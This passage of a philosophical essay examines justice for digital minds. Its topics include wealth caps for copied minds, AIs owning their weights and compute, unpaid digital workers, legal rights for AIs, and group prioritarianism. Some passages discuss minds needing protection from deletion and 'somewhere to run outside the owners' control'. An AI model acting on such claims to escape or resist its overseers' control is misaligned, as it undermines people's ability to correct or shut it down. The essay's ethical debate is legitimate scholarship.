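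A limit on each individual's wealth would work badly for minds that can copy themselves. A million copies with $10,000 each would have $10 billion between them. A million humans would find it hard to agree on how to use that money, but copies with identical aims might not need to discuss it. A limit meant to restrain power would have to count such copies as one holder. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule for elections, under which someone who makes duplicates of themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates.

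### Locked data centres

Suppose a digital mind wants to run on an idle data centre and the owner's software blocks it. On the neutral definition of freedom, the owner has restricted the mind's freedom just as the police restrict that of the man who pitches a tent in somebody's garden. But this assumes the mind has aims and can try to act on them. A simple digital mind that could feel pain but formed no plans would have a claim not to suffer, but locking the data centre would not make it less free.

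On the rights-based definition, the answer depends on what rights the digital mind has. The law currently gives it none, because courts generally treat AI systems as tools or products that cannot own or transfer assets, as *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains. But a libertarian who thinks people have rights before any law exists must also ask whether a digital mind owns itself.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should legally own their weights, the numbers that store what a system learned in training, and the computing resources they need to exist. The paper compares these rights to a human's right to bodily integrity. The comparison is reasonable for the weights but less so for the computing resources. A human who owns only her body can still look for food, but a mind that owned only its weights could do nothing unless someone else chose to run it. A right to computing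 resources is a claim to external things, like a right to food or land, and self-ownership alone has never established such a right.

### An AI company and its unpaid workers

Suppose a million people each pay an AI company $10 a year for help with their taxes. The company spends $3 million of this on hardware, electricity and other costs, and its two owners keep the remaining $7 million. A thousand digital minds do all the work and own nothing. The owners' initial holdings were just, and every customer is happy with the service.

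The example resembles Chamberlain's, but he sold his own skill, while the company's owners sell the work of digital minds. If the minds own themselves and never agreed to work, the owners resemble slaveholders and their profits were not justly acquired. Nozick's principle of rectification would then require the company to compensate the minds. A strict libertarian who accepts that the minds own themselves therefore has a stronger reason to pay them than most of the egalitarian replies provide. If the minds are only tools, the owners are like anyone else who earns money with a machine.

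The table shows what each argument supports when someone applies it to this company.

| Argument | Taxing the owners | Paying the minds |
|---|---|---|
| People hold their shares subject to tax | Permits it | Only with a premise about what the minds are due |
| Much of the profit is economic rent | Supports it | No support |
| Customers agreed only to buy a service | No support by itself | No support by itself |
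| Fair conditions wear away over time | Supports it if the profits keep growing | Only if the minds are members of society |
| Third parties may lose | Supports it if the owners' spending harms others | Supports it if the minds have a claim to a share |
| Wealth gives power over others | Supports it once the fortune is large | Supports protecting them more than paying them |
| Property restricts liberty too | Removes an objection | Removes an objection, if they can be free or unfree |
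| Self-ownership and rectification | No support for a general tax | Supports it if they own themselves |

Taxing the owners and paying the minds are separate measures. Suppose the owners would have run the company for $2 million, so that $5 million of their income is rent. The state could tax away that rent and return $5 to each customer. The distribution among humans would then be closer to D1, but the minds would still have nothing. Alternatively, the company could pay each mind $5,000 and return nothing to the customers.

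The idea of rent is a poor guide to what the minds should receive. If their designers made them love filling in tax forms, they would do it for nothing, and any pay would be rent. But a company should not be able to cancel a worker's claim to wages by designing the worker not to want them. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it. They add that consent is an unreliable safeguard when designers have engineered it, or when an unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a huge exploited class.

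An income of $3.5 million each gives the owners little power over other humans, so the power reply does not yet support taxing them. They have much more power over the minds, because they can switch off any worker who refuses a task. Paying the minds would do little to reduce that power if the owners could still delete them. The minds would need legal protection and somewhere to run outside the owners' control.

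### Legal rights instead of transfers

Some writers would rather let digital minds earn and own wealth than give them part of what humans have. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Matthew Barnett argues that capable AIs will resemble adult humans more than animals or children. On his view, they will need the freedom to earn income, hold property and choose their work more than they need someone to look after them.

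Salib and Goldstein (2026) want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring legal claims, mainly so that humans and AIs have less reason to try to destroy each other. That argument does not require AIs to have moral status. Corporations already have such rights, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that legislators could choose which rights to extend to AI systems. For example, they could let a mind keep its wages without giving each of its copies a vote.

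Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* adds an economic argument for AI rights. Human workers have usually worked and invented less when they could not keep what they produced, and the article predicts the same for AIs with their own goals. Even if AIs with rights consumed half of all resources, faster growth would eventually leave humans with more than they would otherwise have had. If the economy grew by 10% a year with AI rights and 5% without them, humans would reach that point after about 15 years. The article proposes reducing any resulting inequality by taxing large fortunes, "whether held by humans or AIs".

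This has some force as an objection to transfers. If the thousand minds in the company could negotiate wages or leave, they might earn a living without anyone taking money from the nurse. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that unlimited copying could push digital minds' wages down to the cost of running them. If a mind costs $1,000 a year to run, a new copy would do the job for $1,000, and a worker who asked for more would lose the job. The minds would have nothing left at the end of each year, even though they were free and paid.

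A commenter on Barnett's article has a related worry, that economic rights help the most powerful AIs and neglect the most vulnerable. Barnett replies that such rights would help many minds and protect them from abuse, but agrees that attention should not go only to the most capable. Legal rights would therefore not remove the need for limits on copying or for some support. A mind that cannot earn its running costs is in much the same position as Cohen's Infirm, who owns himself but can produce nothing.

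### A guaranteed share for humanity

A view called group prioritarianism resists giving everything to super-beneficiaries by counting the well-being of groups as well as individuals. The better off a group is in total, the less a further gain to it adds to the goodness of the outcome. In one version, goodness is the sum of the square roots of the groups' total well-being. Suppose super-beneficiaries turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently as humans. If humans get *x*% of all resources and super-beneficiaries get *y*%, the best division is the one that maximises

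√*x* + √(1000*y*), where *x* + *y* = 100.

The answer gives super-beneficiaries 1,000 times as much as humans, which leaves humans about 0.1% of the total. This split depends heavily on how quickly further gains lose value.

| How a group's well-being counts | Super-beneficiaries' advantage | Humans' best share |
|---|---|---|
| In full | Any | 0% |
| By its square root | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| By its square root | 10,000 times | 0.01% |
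| By its logarithm | Any | 50% |

The third row matches Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. But the theory doesn't determine which row is right, and a choice between 0.01% and half of everything is too important to leave to the shape of a curve. The division into groups matters just as much. If digital minds formed three groups instead of one, the logarithmic version would give humans a quarter of all resources instead of half.

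The strong version of the view also implies that worlds with different groups cannot be compared. It therefore gives humans no reason to create super-beneficiaries, but it rules out the judgment that a world would become worse if someone made a new group by oppressing part of an old one.

Nozick would object that this is an end-state principle. An egalitarian has reason to hesitate because, on these figures, the formula counts only the total that humans receive. It ranks a world where one person owns humanity's entire share as highly as one where everyone owns an equal part.
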